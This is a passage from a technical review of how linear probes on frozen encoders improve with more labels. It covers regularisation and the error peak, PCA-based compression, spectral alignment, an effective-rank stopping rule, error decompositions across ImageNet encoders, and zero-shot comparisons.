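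Njaradi and colleagues show that a penalty replaces the $1/b$ in this term with $b/(b+\lambda)^2$, which never exceeds $1/(4\lambda)$ however small $b$ gets. The peak disappears, and the error in the right-hand column falls at every step. The best penalty in this example is $\lambda = 50/n$, and with it B overtakes the 50-feature encoder A at about 840 labels instead of 951. The penalty makes little difference far from the peak.

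An unregularised probe can therefore stall or get worse as the number of labels approaches the number of features, then improve again with more labels. Anyone who stops measuring there could mistake the stall for a ceiling. Refitting with a sensible penalty is a quick way to check.

### Choosing how many directions to keep

Shrinking the representation also avoids the peak, but it can raise the floor. The two-stage model of Njaradi and colleagues gives this trade-off exactly.

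Its pretraining step applies principal component analysis (PCA) to $n_u$ unlabelled inputs, each with $D$ coordinates, to find the $m$ perpendicular directions along which they vary most. The regression on those directions then uses $n$ new inputs with labels $y = w^\top x + \xi$, where $\xi$ is noise of variance $\sigma^2$. All inputs are Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction except one, the spike, where the variance is larger. The spike is the structure PCA can find, and the task may or may not depend on it.

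The squared error in the fitted weights is then a sum of three terms:

- The missing signal is the part of $w$ that the fit cannot recover. It includes everything in the discarded directions. When $m$ exceeds $n$, it also includes part of the retained signal, because $n$ labels cannot determine $m$ weights.
- The leaked signal is the extra weight that retained directions receive when the spike correlates them with discarded ones.
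- The variance is $\frac{\min(m,n)}{|m-n|}\,(\sigma^2 + \tau^2)$, where $\tau^2$ is the variance of the discarded signal that the retained directions cannot predict. This term has the peak, now at $n = m$.

The leak, which Njaradi and colleagues describe as a spurious signal, distorts estimates of the true weights but improves prediction. For example, if income and education are correlated and the representation keeps only income, giving income some of education's weight makes the predictions more accurate. In their formula for prediction error, the leak has the opposite sign to the missing signal and cancels part of it.

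As labels become unlimited, $m/n$ goes to zero and the variance term vanishes, along with the part of the missing signal that came from having too few labels. The other terms combine, and the prediction error converges to

$$\sigma^2 + \tau^2.$$

The discarded signal that the retained directions cannot predict sets the floor on test error. Training error converges to the same value, so a large gap between training and test error suggests that the probe has not yet reached its floor.

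For example, let $D = 500$, $\sigma^2 = 0.1$ and $\lVert w\rVert^2 = 1$, with three quarters of $\lVert w\rVert^2$ along the spike, and assume enough unlabelled data for PCA to find the spike exactly. Keeping $m$ directions leaves an error floor of $0.1 + 0.25\,(1 - m/500)$. With only the spike direction, the error is 0.36 at 50 labels, and more labels cannot bring it below 0.35. With all 500 directions, the error is 0.60 at 600 labels, 0.20 at 1,000 and 0.11 at 5,000. The two errors are equal at 700 labels. In this example, the best $m$ is 1 below that point and 500 above it, never a value in between.

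With limited unlabelled data, the best size depends on both sample sizes. For a task that depends on the spike, Njaradi and colleagues find three regimes:

- With few unlabelled and few labelled inputs, it is best to keep nearly everything. PCA cannot locate the spike reliably, so discarding directions would throw away signal almost at random.
- With many unlabelled inputs and few labels, a small representation is best. They consider this the regime closest to modern practice.
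- With many labels, it is again best to keep nearly everything, since the probe can afford to estimate all the weights.

The change from the first regime to the second is abrupt. When there are fewer labels than input coordinates, the error as a function of $m$ peaks at $m = n$ and has a minimum on each side, and a small change in the data can switch which minimum is lower. PCA needs less unlabelled data when the spike stands out more. If the spike has variance $h$, the leading component carries no information about it until $n_u$ exceeds $D/(h-1)^2$. With 500 coordinates, that threshold is 2,000 inputs for a variance of 1.5 but only about 31 for a variance of 5. The best representation is smaller when the labels are noisier, the spike is stronger, or the task depends more on the spike. Over a broad range of sample sizes, adding one unlabelled input lowers the error more than adding one labelled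 input.

A small representation helps partly by avoiding the peak, which a penalty also does. When Njaradi and colleagues added a penalty, discarding directions was favoured under a narrower range of conditions, and with a large enough penalty the two regimes that favour keeping nearly all directions merged. Choosing $m$ therefore helps a well-regularised probe less than the unpenalised theory suggests.

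Learned representations followed the theory less closely than PCA did. In simulations with 200 input coordinates, the best representation size for PCA differed from the predicted size by an average of 8% of the coordinates. The average gap was 9% for a linear autoencoder (a network trained to compress its input and reconstruct it) and 19% for a nonlinear one, with larger gaps where pretraining data was scarce.

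### Tests on language models

For a more realistic test, Njaradi and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved checkpoints from throughout pretraining. They used the number of training steps as a proxy for the amount of unlabelled data. At each checkpoint, they ran PCA on the model's features for pretraining text and kept the top $m$ directions. They then trained a linear probe to classify film-review sentences by sentiment, using between 100 and 67,349 labels.

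With 2,000 labels, the checkpoints with more pretraining gained from stronger compression, as the theory predicts. With the full labelled set, accuracy rose steadily with $m$, which also fits the theory. But with about 100 labels the best $m$ was high again, although a small representation should help most when pretraining is plentiful and labels are few.

Njaradi and colleagues attribute this to weak alignment between the sentiment task and the leading directions of the pretraining text, which is possible under the model. If encoder B's task were unrelated to the directions that PCA kept, the probe would do no better than predicting the average label, with an error of 1.10. Using all 500 features gives an error of 0.93 at 100 labels and 0.60 at 600, so discarding features would help only near the peak at 500 labels. But they report that the best $m$ varied more from run to run at the smallest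 label counts. With six runs per setting, the result could be mostly noise, and it is weak evidence for the explanation or against the theory.

PCA matched or beat the full features at every label budget, but the comparison favors PCA. Its reported score in each run was the highest validation accuracy across several values of $m$, the number of directions kept, and one option was to keep them all. Taking the best of several noisy scores produces an apparent gain even when compression doesn't improve accuracy.

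Their test with corrupted labels is more convincing because it varies only the label noise and checks a predicted direction of change. They replaced up to 80% of the training labels in nine language tasks with random ones, and ran PCA on the features of each task's own text. The best $m$, averaged over the tasks, fell from 185 to 99 out of 512 for a model with 70 million parameters, and from 321 to 147 out of 1,024 for one with 410 million. The decline was not perfectly regular, and in the smallest task, with 634 training examples, the best $m$ rose, which they attribute to instability. Even with clean labels, the best $m$ differed greatly between tasks. In the smaller model it averaged 17 directions for judging whether a sentence is grammatical and 364 for judging whether one sentence follows from another, so no single representation size would suit both.

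### Eigenvalue decay and alignment in image networks

Wei and colleagues found that pretraining makes the features of residual networks, a standard kind of image network, higher-dimensional. As features for each image, they used the gradient of the network's output with respect to every weight, a vector with millions of entries, instead of the usual encoder outputs. A linear model on these gradients comes much closer to fine-tuning than a probe on the last layer does. On CIFAR-100, the error rates were 33.9% for the last layer, 19.0% for the gradients and 15.9% for fine-tuning.

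In these features the eigenvalues fall off roughly as a power of their rank, $\mu_i \sim i^{-1-\gamma}$, and the squared weights behave like $(w^\top v_i)^2 \sim i^{-\delta}$. A larger $\gamma$ means faster decay and so a lower effective dimension. A larger $\delta$ means better alignment. The shape of the learning curve then follows from the threshold picture. After $n$ labels the probe has learned roughly the first $n$ directions, and the remaining error is the signal in the rest:

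$$\sum_{i>n} \mu_i (w^\top v_i)^2 \;\sim\; \sum_{i>n} i^{-1-\gamma-\delta} \;\sim\; n^{-(\gamma+\delta)}.$$

Earlier theory had established this rate for ridge regression with the best penalty and no label noise. Wei and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ and $\delta$ from training data and compared their sum with the measured exponent.

| Task and network | Decay $\gamma$ | Alignment $\delta$ | Predicted exponent | Measured exponent |
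| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fashion-MNIST, random weights | 0.657 | −0.462 | 0.195 | 0.166 |
| Fashion-MNIST, pretrained | 0.353 | −0.149 | 0.204 | 0.188 |
| CIFAR-10, random weights | 0.535 | −0.468 | 0.066 | 0.059 |
| CIFAR-10, pretrained | 0.270 | −0.089 | 0.181 | 0.162 |
| CIFAR-100, random weights | 0.482 | −0.466 | 0.016 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-100, pretrained | 0.257 | −0.128 | 0.128 | 0.124 |

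In all three pairs, the pretrained network has the slower decay and therefore the higher-dimensional features, but its alignment is better by enough to make the sum larger. The benefit varies by dataset. On CIFAR-100, doubling the labels cuts the squared error by about 8% with pretrained features and 1% with random ones. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey images of clothing, the figures are 12% and 11%, so pretraining hardly changed the rate.

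With an exponent of 0.124, the squared error still falls slowly as labels are added. Halving it would take about 270 times as many labels, even though the curve has no floor.

Wei and colleagues also show why such a curve is hard to tell from a true plateau. One extra feature with a tiny variance and a huge weight can imitate label noise, and as its variance goes to zero, ridge regression on the imitation becomes indistinguishable from ridge regression on the noisy labels. At any given label budget, error that more labels can't remove therefore looks the same as signal in directions whose variance is too low for the probe to have learned them yet. The two are easier to tell apart with ordinary encoder outputs, which have only a few hundred or a few thousand directions. Once there are many times more labels than features, no unlearned directions remain, so a plateau in a well-fitted probe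 must come from error that more labels can't remove.

Measures that leave out alignment did badly in their tests. An estimate based on the eigenvalues alone, even with two parameters fitted to the observed errors, gave an exponent of 0.008 for the random network on Fashion-MNIST, where the measured one was 0.166. One based on the size of the fitted weights predicted that error would rise with more labels. Generalised cross-validation did much better. It estimates test error from the training set alone, by dividing the training error by

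$$\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\lambda}{\lambda+\hat\mu_i}\Big)^2,$$

where $\hat\mu_i$ are the eigenvalues of the sample covariance. The training error depends on the labels, so alignment comes in through it. Across five combinations of dataset and network, the correlation between this estimate and the true error was between 0.979 and 0.999. Someone who cannot spare labels for a test set could use it to draw a learning curve in squared error, though not in accuracy.

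### Effective rank as a signal to stop labelling

Gupta (2026), in *The Geometry of Saturation*, proposes a simpler signal that uses only the spectrum. It relies on the effective rank, a continuous count of the directions in which features vary appreciably. Divide each eigenvalue by their total to get shares $p_i$. Then

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big).$$

Four equal eigenvalues give an effective rank of 4, and shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2. Gupta computes this for the within-class covariance, which measures how examples vary around the mean of their own class, and divides it by the number of shots $K$:

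$$S(K) = \frac{\text{effective rank of the within-class covariance}}{K}.$$

Gupta's rule is to stop labelling when $S(K)$ falls below 0.02. The idea is that new examples add new directions at first and later only repeat earlier ones.

The test covers 49 tasks with two, five or ten classes. The data are mostly small images of digits, letters, clothing and everyday objects, plus one table of clinical measurements. The three feature sets are 50 principal components of the raw inputs, CLIP features and DINOv2 features. For each task, Gupta trained unregularised logistic regression on 50 random draws at each shot count, doubling the count each time. This gave 492 pairs of an index value and the accuracy gained by doubling the labels from that point. The rank correlation between the two was 0.64, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 0.72.

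Much of that correlation comes from how the index is defined. The index has $K$ in its denominator, and gains from doubling shrink with $K$ on almost any learning curve, so $1/K$ alone would also correlate with those gains. After controlling for $\log K$, Gupta finds a correlation of 0.32. The spectrum seems to add some information, but much less than the uncontrolled correlation suggests.

The stopping rule has hardly been tested. The index fell below 0.02 in only 9 of the 492 pairs, all from two-class tasks on principal components, and never with CLIP or DINOv2. Doubling the labels in those nine cases gained 0.19 points on average, so stopping was right each time, but Gupta chose the threshold using the same data. Since the index approaches the effective rank divided by $K$, reaching 0.02 takes about 50 labels per class for each unit of effective rank. CLIP features have effective ranks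 between 39 and 97, so they would need roughly 2,000 to 4,900 labels per class, but the CLIP experiments stopped at 256.

Gupta reports that the rule made the right decision 75% of the time, but the paper's own counts give 55%. The rule was right in all 9 cases where it stopped and in 261 of the 483 where it continued. Always continuing would have been right 53% of the time. The paper also oddly counts a drop in accuracy of more than one point as a "meaningful gain", and therefore as a reason to continue.

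Gupta used six synthetic tasks to check the theory under controlled conditions, and the correlation was negative in all six. These tasks tested the theory poorly, because the effective rank was between 47 and 49 whether Gupta planted 3 strong directions or 40. On five of the real tasks, the correlation rose from 0.55 without a regularisation penalty to 0.84 with a strong one. The error peak may partly explain this rise, because it makes the gains of an unregularised probe erratic.

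Two of Gupta's claims about the index are wrong. The index is not label-free, because computing it requires the class of every example, both to subtract the class means and to count the shots. It does avoid the need for a separate labelled validation set. Gupta also claims that any invertible linear map of the features leaves the index unchanged, because $A\Sigma A^\top$ has the same eigenvalues as $\Sigma$. This is true for rotations but not for every invertible map. If $\Sigma$ is the $2 \times 2$ identity and $A = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$, the eigenvalues change from 1 and 1 to 100 and 1, and the effective rank falls from 2 to about 1.06.

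The error matters in practice because people routinely rescale features, and whitening, which gives every direction the same variance, would raise the effective rank to its maximum. When the classes overlap, a fully fitted unregularised logistic regression makes the same predictions before and after rescaling or whitening, because its weights adjust to compensate. Another label is then as useful as before, but the index changes, and the advice to stop labelling may change with it.

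The index also does not measure alignment or the floor. It goes to zero as $K$ grows for every encoder, good or bad. Among the tasks that reached the threshold, the best accuracy was 99.8% for telling a handwritten 0 from a 1 and 83.3% for telling a pullover from a shirt. More labels would raise accuracy little on the pullover and shirt task, but the index cannot show whether better features would help.

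## Few-label and full-label accuracy compared across many encoders

If the theory is right, an encoder with a high error floor can still be more accurate than others when labels are scarce. Dubois and colleagues tested this on 169 encoders, which span 28 pretraining objectives, 20 architectures and seven years of research. They trained each probe to classify ImageNet photographs using all 1.28 million labels, 1% of them, or a few per class.

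They computed each encoder's features once and retuned the probe at every label budget. Computing the features only once made it practical to compare so many encoders, but it meant the probe was not trained on altered copies of the images, which lowers accuracy by about one point on average. They pretrained only 14 of the encoders themselves and downloaded the rest, so the sample depends on what other groups chose to release.

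| Encoder | All labels | 1% (13 per class) | 3 per class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SwAV RN50w4 | 76.2% | 56.2% | 36.9% |
| MSN ViT-L16 | 74.3% | 70.0% | 62.7% |
| MSN ViT-L7 | 79.9% | 74.9% | 69.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L14 | 85.0% | 75.2% | 62.9% |
| MUGS ViT-S16, 1,536 features | 77.3% | 62.9% | 49.6% |
| MUGS ViT-S16, 384 features | 77.0% | 66.6% | 57.9% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H14, 1,280 features | 84.4% | 75.8% | 63.7% |
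| OpenCLIP ViT-H14, 1,024 features | 84.3% | 76.5% | 65.5% |

SwAV, MSN and MUGS are self-supervised methods, and OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP. RN50w4 is a ResNet-50 made four times as wide. ViT stands for vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into square patches. The letter after "ViT" gives the network's size, and the number gives the width of a patch in pixels.

SwAV beats the MSN ViT-L16 by 2 points with all labels but trails it by 26 points with three labels per class. CLIP beats the MSN ViT-L7 by 5 points with all labels but trails it by 7 with three per class. Dubois and colleagues also identified the best encoders within five groups, defined by architecture and pretraining data. The encoder with the best full-label accuracy did not have the best 3-shot accuracy in any group.

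The two MUGS rows come from a single network. The larger feature set joins the summary vectors of its last four layers, and the smaller one keeps only the last. Using only the last layer lowers accuracy by 0.3 points with all labels but raises it by 8.3 points with three labels per class. The 1,152 extra features therefore reduced few-label accuracy even though both probes had a tuned penalty. Anyone with few labels can try dropping the earlier layers' features on their own encoder, since this doesn't require retraining it.

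### Splitting the error into four parts

To explain these reversals, Dubois and colleagues divide a probe's error into four components. The definitions involve encoders pretrained on unlimited data, which nobody has. Their solution is to keep one encoder and change which images the probe trains on and which it is tested on. They measure four error rates:

- $\hat R_1$ is the training error of a network with the same architecture trained on the labels from end to end.
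- $\hat R_2$ is the probe's error on the same ImageNet training images it learned from.
- $\hat R_3$ is the error on 50,000 training images withheld from the probe. The encoder saw these images during pretraining, without labels.
- $\hat R_4$ is the ordinary test error, on images that neither the encoder nor the probe has seen.

The components are the steps from each rate to the next:

$$\hat R_4 = \underbrace{\hat R_1}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{(\hat R_2-\hat R_1)}_{\text{usability}} + \underbrace{(\hat R_3-\hat R_2)}_{\text{probe generalisation}} + \underbrace{(\hat R_4-\hat R_3)}_{\text{encoder generalisation}}$$

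Approximation error means the architecture cannot do the task at all. Usability error means pretraining did not produce features a linear classifier can use. Probe generalisation is an estimate of the estimation error, and the other three components make up the error floor.

| Component (points of error) | SwAV RN50w4 | MSN ViT-L16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approximation | 0.0 | 0.6 |
| Usability | 0.2 | 4.5 |
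| Probe generalisation | 19.9 | 12.6 |
| Encoder generalisation | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Total | 23.8 | 25.7 |

On these figures, SwAV has a much lower floor, but its probe needs many more labels to get near it. This matches the two-encoder example from the theory, where the encoder with 500 features eventually overtook the one with 50.

Encoder generalisation is the hardest component to interpret. It is meant to measure the benefit of having seen an image during pretraining, so it should be near zero for an encoder that did not pretrain on ImageNet. Yet it is 2.0 points for CLIP ViT-L14 and 2.7 for OpenCLIP ViT-H14. Perhaps ImageNet's validation images are slightly harder than its training images, in which case part of this component is unrelated to pretraining. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their estimators require the probe's training images to be part of the pretraining data.

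Some design choices trade one component of the error for another. Encoders with more features, for example, tend to have lower usability error but higher probe generalisation error. Other choices, including smaller patches, longer pretraining and more crops of each photograph, seem to improve accuracy at every label budget. With DINO, changing a ViT-B from 16-pixel to 8-pixel patches raised full-label accuracy from 76.9% to 78.6% and accuracy with 1% of the labels from 67.5% to 70.3%. Most of these findings are correlations across published models that differ in many ways, and Dubois and colleagues do not claim they are causal.

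### Predicting few-label accuracy

Their appendix combines the components into a scaling law for the error with $n$ labels. Write $A$, $U$, $P$ and $E$ for approximation, usability, probe generalisation and encoder generalisation, and $N$ for the full 1.28 million labels:

$$R(n) \approx A + E + (1-W)\,U + (W\,U + P)\left(\frac{N}{n}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

The fit to all encoders together gives $\alpha = 0.15$ and $W = 0.51$. With that exponent, the last term doubles each time the number of labels falls by a factor of 100. With that value of $W$, about half of the usability error goes into the part that grows as labels become scarcer.

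The law explained 94% of the variance in held-out results, and 91% when those results all came from encoders published in 2022. A standard five-parameter scaling law explained 31% in the first case and did worse than a constant in the second. But the comparison is uneven, because the new law uses each encoder's own error components. These add up to the measured error at $n = N$, so the law is exact there by construction. Its main use is to predict few-label accuracy for an encoder whose full-label accuracy is already known.

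The law correctly predicts that the MSN ViT-L16 has a lower error than SwAV, but it underestimates the gap. With 1% of the labels, it predicts errors of 43.6% for SwAV and 40.5% for MSN, while the measured errors were 43.8% and 30.0%. With three labels per class, it predicts a gap of 6 points, while the measured gap was 26. The law gives every encoder the same exponent, so it cannot describe a curve as flat as MSN's.

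It puts the crossover point between the two at about 150 labels per class. The true one is probably later, since MSN does much better at 13 per class than the law expects. A straight line on a logarithmic axis between the measured accuracies would put it at around 700. (The published table cannot settle this. It repeats the 5-shot errors in its 30-shot column, which leaves nothing between 13 and 1,280 labels per class.)

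### Is a shortage of labels still the largest error?

Dubois and colleagues conclude that probe generalisation is now the largest source of error, even when the probe is trained on all of ImageNet's labels. Usability error used to be the largest, but it fell steadily between 2016 and 2019, mostly because of advances in contrastive pretraining. Since then, much of the improvement has come from lower probe generalisation error. If they are right, most of the remaining error would disappear with enough labels, and few full-label results would be close to the highest accuracy a probe could reach with more labels.

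The conclusion depends on using training error to estimate the floor. Training error is usually too low, because a probe can fit some labels that its features do not predict in general. It only has to score the correct class above the other 999 for each training image, which is often possible with several weights per image. The probe on SwAV RN50w4 has 8,192 features for each of 1,000 classes, or 8.2 million weights for 1.28 million images, so its training error of 0.2% is a poor estimate of its floor. Tuning lowers the estimate further, because Dubois and colleagues chose the settings for this measurement to do well on the training images. They note that the estimate is biased downwards, but they still base the conclusion on it.

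The two MUGS feature sets show how large the bias can be. Adding up the components gives training errors of 6.5% with 1,536 features and 14.4% with 384. Both probes had an error of 19.3% on withheld training images. The probe generalisation component is therefore 12.8 points with 1,536 features and 4.9 with 384, although the probes are equally accurate on new examples. The larger set contains the smaller one, so its floor may be somewhat lower. But the floor lies between the training error and the error on withheld images, and with 1,536 features that range is too wide to say which component is largest.

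With 384 features the range is narrow enough, and it contradicts the conclusion. At most about 5 points come from having too few labels, and at least 14 come from the representation. The same holds for three other small vision transformers with 384 features:

| Encoder, 384 features | Training error | Probe generalisation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MUGS ViT-S16 | 14.4 | 4.9 |
| MSN ViT-S16 | 15.5 | 5.1 |
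| iBOT ViT-S16 | 15.9 | 4.5 |
| DINO ViT-S16 | 16.3 | 4.3 |

The published table leaves the usability error blank for all four, so they did not count towards the finding.

Learning curves offer a second check that does not use training error. The MSN ViT-L16 gained only 4.3 points when its labels increased a hundredfold, from 1% of ImageNet to all of it. If its estimation error shrinks slowly, halving over that range as it would under the scaling law, then 4.3 points of that error remain with all the labels, far below the 12.6 in the decomposition. If it shrinks as $1/\sqrt n$, only about half a point remains. Either way, most of the error counted in the decomposition as probe generalisation is part of this encoder's floor.

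SwAV, by contrast, gained 20 points over the same range. That gain implies 20 points of remaining estimation error with the slow exponent, almost exactly the figure in the decomposition, but only 2 with $1/\sqrt n$. Two measurements can't show which exponent is right, but SwAV could well keep improving with more labels than ImageNet has. The claim that labels are the bottleneck is plausible for very wide encoders but wrong for small transformers and the MSN ViT-L16.

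### Zero-shot classifiers as a check on the floor

With image-text encoders, one can find part of the estimation error without a large labelled set. A zero-shot classifier uses no labelled images from the task. The text encoder turns several descriptions of each class, such as "a photo of a dog", into vectors. Their average, scaled to length one, is the class vector $c_j$. Cherti and colleagues assign each image to the class whose vector has the largest cosine similarity with the image's features $z$.

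For a given image, ranking the classes by cosine similarity is the same as ranking them by $c_j^\top z$. A zero-shot classifier is therefore a linear classifier on the frozen features, with weights that come from text. The best linear probe must do at least as well. If $R_{\text{zero}}$ is the zero-shot error, then

$$R_{\text{lin}} \le R_{\text{zero}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_n - R_{\text{lin}} \;\ge\; R_n - R_{\text{zero}}.$$

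When a few-shot probe does worse than the zero-shot classifier on the same features, the whole gap is estimation error. The features contain information that a linear classifier can use, but the probe had too few labels to find the right weights.

Cherti and colleagues report a zero-shot ImageNet accuracy of 75.5% for CLIP ViT-L14. In Dubois and colleagues' benchmark, linear probes on the same encoder at its standard image size scored about 62% with three labels per class, 67.9% with five and 74.5% with 13. The shortage of labels therefore accounts for at least 13 points of the error at three labels per class. Judging by the slope of the curve on either side of 13, a probe would need roughly 15 to 20 labels per class to match the zero-shot classifier. OpenCLIP ViT-H14 also needs more than 13, since its probe scored 75.8% with 13 labels per class and its zero-shot accuracy is 78.0%.

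With all labels, however, the CLIP probe reached 84.5%, 9 points above the zero-shot classifier. The zero-shot classifier also relies on supervision, because CLIP learned where to place its class vectors from 400 million captioned images. A probe trained from scratch has to learn the same positions from a few labeled photographs.

Language encoders can also classify without labels, but the comparison is less clean. *Fine-Tuning Without Gradients?* (Uddin, Farazi and colleagues, 2026) compared several classifiers on a frozen RoBERTa-large, a language model trained to fill in missing words. One task was SST-2, which involves classifying sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The zero-shot classifier puts the sentence into a template with a blank, such as "It was ___", and compares the model's scores for positive and negative words in the blank. It adds up the scores from 16 templates.

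| Labels | Probe on the plain sentence | Probe on the blank | Zero-shot |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 69.9% | 86.5% | 92.9% |
| 512 | 82.9% | 89.8% | 92.7% |
| 2,048 | 86.4% | 91.5% | 92.9% |
| 8,192 | 87.9% | 92.1% | 93.0% |

(Zero-shot accuracy varies slightly because the method subtracts the average score over the training sentences. It does not use their labels.)

With 64 labels, the ordinary probe is 23 points less accurate than the zero-shot classifier. The encoder clearly has the information, since its weights are the same in both cases. A shortage of labels explains most of the gap, because the probe gains 18 points by 8,192 labels, but it may not explain the remaining 5. The two classifiers use different features, so the inequality for CLIP does not apply, and the lowest error achievable with the plain sentence's features may be higher.

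The middle column supports this. The probe there uses the model's features at the blank in a single template, and it closes most of the gap with 64 labels. With 8,192 labels, it comes within a point of the zero-shot classifier. Asking the question in the input seems to make the model encode sentiment in directions that a linear probe can learn from few labels.

Uddin and colleagues tuned the penalty on 1,024 further labelled sentences, so a badly chosen penalty does not explain the low score at 64 labels. That score varied a lot, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over three draws.

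SST-2 also suits zero-shot classification unusually well. Averaged over the 11 datasets used to develop the method, the ordinary probe was 10 points behind the zero-shot classifier at 64 labels and level with it at 512. On six other datasets, most of them with more classes, the probe led by 63.0% to 59.1% at 512 labels. On one of the six, where the task is to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, the zero-shot classifier got only 45.1% right, while answering "yes" every time would get 69.1%, so its result there provides no information about the floor.

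Uddin and colleagues combine the zero-shot word scores with classifiers fitted to features from many templates and layers, choosing among 113 candidates. With 64 labels, this averaged 91.3% on the development datasets, compared with 87.3% for zero-shot and 86.5% for the probe on the blank. With 512 labels, the best single candidate most often included the zero-shot scores. However, the combination is more complicated than a linear probe and needs 17 passes through the encoder per text.

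### What newer encoders improved

Between 2020 and 2022, better encoders raised accuracy at every label budget, but the gain was largest with few labels. SimCLR, an early contrastive method, scored 68.2% with all labels and 42.1% with 1% of them, using a ResNet-50 with 24 million parameters. The MSN ViT-S16, which is about the same size at 22 million parameters, scored 76.1% with all labels and 67.5% with 1%. Accuracy therefore rose by 8 points with all labels and 25 points with 1%. Both the architecture and the pretraining method changed, so we can't tell from this comparison which mattered more.

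Most evidence on more recent encoders concerns full-label accuracy. *DINOv3* (2025) introduced a self-supervised encoder with 7 billion parameters and tested it with linear probes trained on all of ImageNet. On ImageNet's validation images, the encoder's accuracy was 0.7 to 0.9 points lower than that of SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder, which were trained on image-text pairs. The three encoders were nearly equal on two other versions of the test, one with new photographs and one with corrected labels. A difference of under a point on the original test may therefore reflect the test's labels more than the quality of the features.

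The best encoders now score almost the same on that test. *DINOv3* lists three large supervised encoders, of which the weakest scored 89.0% and the strongest 89.5%. On ObjectNet, a set of everyday objects photographed in unusual positions and places, the same two scored 69.6% and 74.3%. DINOv3's improvement over its predecessor, DINOv2, is also clearest on harder images. With probes trained on ordinary ImageNet photographs, it scored 13 points higher than DINOv2 on ObjectNet, 10 points higher on artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes and 6 points higher on sketches.

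Newer encoders improved the best linear-probe results much more on tasks that require a label for every part of an image. In semantic segmentation, a linear probe classifies each patch, and the score measures how much the predicted regions overlap the true ones. Depth estimation predicts the distance to each part of the scene and is scored by error, so lower is better.

| Encoder | Segmentation score (ADE20k) | Depth error (NYUv2) |
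| --- | --- | --- |
| Perception Encoder | 38.9 | 0.590 |
| SigLIP 2 | 42.7 | 0.494 |
| Web-DINO | 42.7 | 0.466 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 0.372 |
| DINOv3 | 55.9 | 0.309 |

The two image-text encoders that narrowly lead on ImageNet trail DINOv3 by at least 13 points on segmentation. The error floor depends on both the encoder and the task, so ImageNet rankings poorly predict performance on tasks that depend on where things are in an image. Size does not explain DINOv3's lead, because Web-DINO also has 7 billion parameters.

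How the probe is trained can still affect accuracy slightly. DINOv3's release included an ImageNet probe only for the largest model. *CanViT* (2026) trained probes for the five smaller models, and all five matched or beat DINOv3's reported accuracies on corrected labels. *CanViT* also shows how to recover the point of accuracy that Dubois and colleagues lost by saving features in advance. The images are altered before the features are computed, and several differently altered copies are saved.

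Newer encoders have also improved with few labels, though the evidence is thinner. The linear probe of Bär and colleagues reached 79.6% with five labels per class, 7 points above the best 5-shot result in the benchmark of Dubois and colleagues, which came from the MSN ViT-L7. With 25 labels per class it reached 82.4%, more than the 79.9% that the MSN ViT-L7 reached with every label. The encoder that Bär and colleagues used therefore improved on MSN in both few-label and full-label accuracy. DINOv3's full-label ImageNet results don't show whether it also needs fewer labels than DINOv2.

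Comparing label budgets across studies is risky because the procedures often differ. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (2026) probes frozen encoders with 50 images per class and with all of ImageNet. It averages the features of all patches and tunes a penalty for the smaller budget, but follows the DINOv2 procedure for the larger one. Part of any difference between the two accuracies may therefore come from the procedure rather than the extra labels.

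Pretraining data can also distort comparisons between encoders. According to *Text Is Just Another Shot in Vision-Language Models*, part of DINOv3's pretraining collection came from searching for images similar to those in certain existing datasets. Its developers did not list these datasets or document any removal of benchmark images. Web-DINO's images came from a pool filtered to exclude benchmark images. If DINOv3's pretraining data did include test images, they were unlabelled, and the encoder generalisation component roughly indicates how much pretraining on them would help. For most encoders pretrained on ImageNet, this component was 3 to 4 points. An advantage of that size would matter on ImageNet, where the leading encoders are within a point of each other, but it is much smaller than DINOv3's 13-point gain on ObjectNet.

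## Experiments that vary the labels, the layer or the frozen weights

Published encoders differ in architecture, pretraining data and training method, so comparing two of them rarely shows why one probe levels off earlier than the other. Experiments that keep one pretrained network and change one thing at a time are more informative. They can vary the number of labels, the layer the probe reads, the kind of probe, or how much of the network stays frozen. In the experiments below, the test data resemble the labelled training data.

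### Synthetic images with plenty of labels

Newell and Deng (2020), in *How Useful is Self-Supervised Pretraining for Visual Tasks?*, used computer-rendered images, which don't need to be labelled by hand. Each image in their classification task shows one of ten kinds of object, such as a chair or a car. Versions of the task differ in whether texture, colour, viewpoint and lighting are each simple or varied. They rendered 240,000 images for most versions and 480,000 for those with varied viewpoints, and held out 15% for validation and testing.

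Newell and Deng pretrained a small residual network on the training images in four ways, without using the labels. Two of the methods are contrastive. AMDIM matches altered copies of an image, including their local features, and CMC matches an image's brightness channel with its colour channels. The other two are rotation training, in which the network predicts which way up an image is, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses each image and reconstructs it. After pretraining, they froze each network and trained a linear layer on every available label. "Ordinary training" in the table means training the same architecture on the labels from random weights.

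| What varies | Ordinary training | AMDIM | CMC | Rotation | Autoencoder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (simplest images) | 98.5% | 96.9% | 88.7% | 31.4% | 71.7% |
| Colour | 96.2% | 94.9% | 88.9% | 30.0% | 63.8% |
| Colour, lighting | 93.8% | 89.8% | 87.5% | 39.7% | 51.0% |
| Colour, viewpoint, lighting | 92.1% | 77.4% | 72.5% | 30.6% | 35.7% |
| Texture | 97.4% | 92.5% | 91.3% | 32.2% | 72.8% |
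| Texture, viewpoint, lighting | 91.8% | 73.0% | 69.9% | 37.6% | 26.9% |
| Texture, colour | 95.3% | 80.4% | 90.8% | 25.4% | 36.8% |
| All four | 91.5% | 74.5% | 69.0% | 32.9% | 31.5% |

On the hardest images, the best probe scores 17 points below ordinary training. Almost all of that gap is an error floor, because the probes had at least 200,000 labels for ten classes, which leaves very little room for estimation error. A mismatch between pretraining and task does not explain the gap either, because the encoders were pretrained on the same images.

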